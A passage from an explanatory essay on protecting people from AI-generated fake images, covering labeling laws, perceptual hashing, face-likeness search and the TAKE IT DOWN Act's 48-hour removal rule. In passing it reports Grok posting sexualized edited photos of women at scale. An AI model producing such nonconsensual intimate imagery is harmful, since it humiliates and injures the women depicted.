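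Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second test, in March 2026, of more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled the most, at 67%. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105. Some of these failures were clearly avoidable. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI, so the technology can work when a platform reads a company's signals.

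New laws may improve this. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies, starting in August 2026, to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them. OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU in October 2026 to comply. California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in their images and offer a free checking tool from August 2026. From January 2027, it also requires large platforms to show users the provenance data they find, and forbids them from knowingly removing it.

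These rules require services to disclose that a picture is generated, but not to get consent from the person it shows. A service that generates a picture of Anna at a rally she never attended can comply by marking it as the law requires, even if it didn't ask her.

### When everyone knows the picture is fake

A reliable label helps most when the harm depends on people believing the picture is real. If an employer is about to discipline Anna over a picture of her drunk at work, proof that ChatGPT made it could save her job, though she would still have had to defend herself against something that never happened.

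Proof that a picture is synthetic helps much less when the picture is intimate or humiliating. Anyone who read the threads where Grok posted its edited photos of women could tell that the pictures were synthetic, but they were still harmful. A label on a fake nude of a schoolgirl wouldn't stop her classmates from passing it around.

Fakes can be cruel even when they aren't meant to deceive anyone. In January 2026, Indicator described synthetic videos of Renée Good as a form of dehumanization, in an article about people using deepfakes to mock tragic deaths. Getting such material taken down matters more than proving it is fake.

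### Finding copies of a known picture

To remove a picture, a platform has to find it, often in many slightly different copies. A cryptographic hash can't match these copies because saving the picture at a different quality changes the hash completely. Platforms therefore use a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when a picture changes slightly.

A simple version of image matching shrinks the picture to an 8 by 8 grid of grey squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one, which gives 64 bits. A compressed copy might differ from the original in three bits, while an unrelated picture would differ in about 32. If the platform counts ten or fewer differences as a match, an unrelated picture with random bits would match by accident about once in 100 million comparisons.

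False matches add up across a long list, as they do with face recognition. If each picture were checked against two million stored hashes, about 2% of innocent pictures would match at least one. Real systems therefore use longer hashes. Real pictures also aren't random, so similar scenes match by accident more often than calculated here.

StopNCII is a free service that uses hashes to protect adults when someone shares or threatens to share their intimate images. Software on the person's device computes the hash, so the picture never has to leave the device. StopNCII passes the hash to partner platforms, which can look for matches and block them. The UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* puts the number of protected images at two million. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs a similar service, Take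 It Down, for pictures of people under 18.

This approach suits private individuals well because it doesn't require fame, a lawyer or a face database, and it works equally well for real and synthetic pictures. But Anna needs a copy of the picture, and she may know only that it is going around. The hash also protects her only on platforms that take part, and the UK Safer Internet Centre is still urging more platforms to join. StopNCII accepts only intimate images, so it doesn't cover a picture of her drunk at work.

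#### Why a new variant escapes

A perceptual hash describes the layout of light and dark in a picture, not the person in it. If someone generates a second fake nude of Anna in a different pose and room, its hash may differ from the first one's as much as the hash of a stranger's holiday photo would. Google's *Transparency Report* explains, in connection with child abuse material, that hashing finds images that someone has already identified.

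Loosening the match threshold wouldn't solve this. In the 64-bit example, accepting up to 20 differences would still miss most new variants, and an unrelated picture would match a given hash about once in 500 comparisons. Practically every picture on the platform would therefore match at least one hash in a list of two million.

Before image generators, an abuser usually had a limited number of intimate photos, and platforms could use each photo's hash to block copies of it. Now the abuser can make another picture in seconds, while the person depicted has to find and report each one.

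### Searching for the face instead

Likeness detection avoids this problem by searching for a person's face instead of a particular picture, so it can find variants that nobody has reported before. The person gives the service a reference photo or video, and the service compares the resulting face embedding with faces in newly uploaded material. YouTube began offering a tool like this in October 2025, but at first only to creators who earn money from their videos through its partner programme, which excluded private individuals who don't post videos.

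Offering the tool to everyone would raise the same problems of consent and false matches as a face recognition gate. At a false match rate of one in a million, a platform that receives 100 million faces a day would send Anna about 100 pictures of other women daily. The platform would also have to verify who was asking, because a stalker could otherwise upload Anna's photo and receive a list of every place she appears.

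A correct match shows only that a picture looks like Anna. It could be a fake, a colleague's snapshot from the office party or her own profile photo, so she would have to look through the results herself. That could be distressing for someone who has been the target of sexual fakes. Unlike a hash search, a face search might find pictures she didn't know about, but it would miss those where her face is hidden and those shared outside the platform.

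### Forty-eight hours

The 48-hour removal rule in the US TAKE IT DOWN Act took effect on 19 May 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*, platforms must also give people a way to report intimate images and remove identical copies along with the reported image. The law covers authentic pictures as well as fakes, so Anna doesn't have to prove that hers is fake.

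The FTC enforces these rules. Its *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) warns of civil penalties of $53,088 per violation and directs people to a website where they can report platforms that ignore requests. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, reports that the FTC reminded at least 15 large companies of the deadline on 11 May. On 20 May, one day after the rules took effect, the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen unnamed companies that appeared not to comply. These letters suggest some platforms weren't ready, but they don't show what share of requests platforms now meet on time.

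The law requires platforms to make "reasonable efforts" to find known identical copies, but Orrick notes that this standard is also uncertain. A strict reading of "identical" might exclude cropped or recompressed versions, although a perceptual hash could find many of them. A new picture of the same woman is clearly not identical, so it needs a new request.

Two days is fast for a legal process, but images can spread on a social network much sooner. At the rate Conger and colleagues estimated for January, Grok would have posted about 400,000 sexualized images of women in 48 hours. If somebody shares a fake nude in a class group chat on Monday morning, the whole school may have seen it by lunch, and removing it on Wednesday won't delete the copies on students' phones.

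A platform can remove only what is on its own service. Google, for instance, can remove a page with child abuse material from its search results but can't delete the material from the website that hosts it. If the site's owners are beyond the reach of US authorities, they may ignore requests to remove it.
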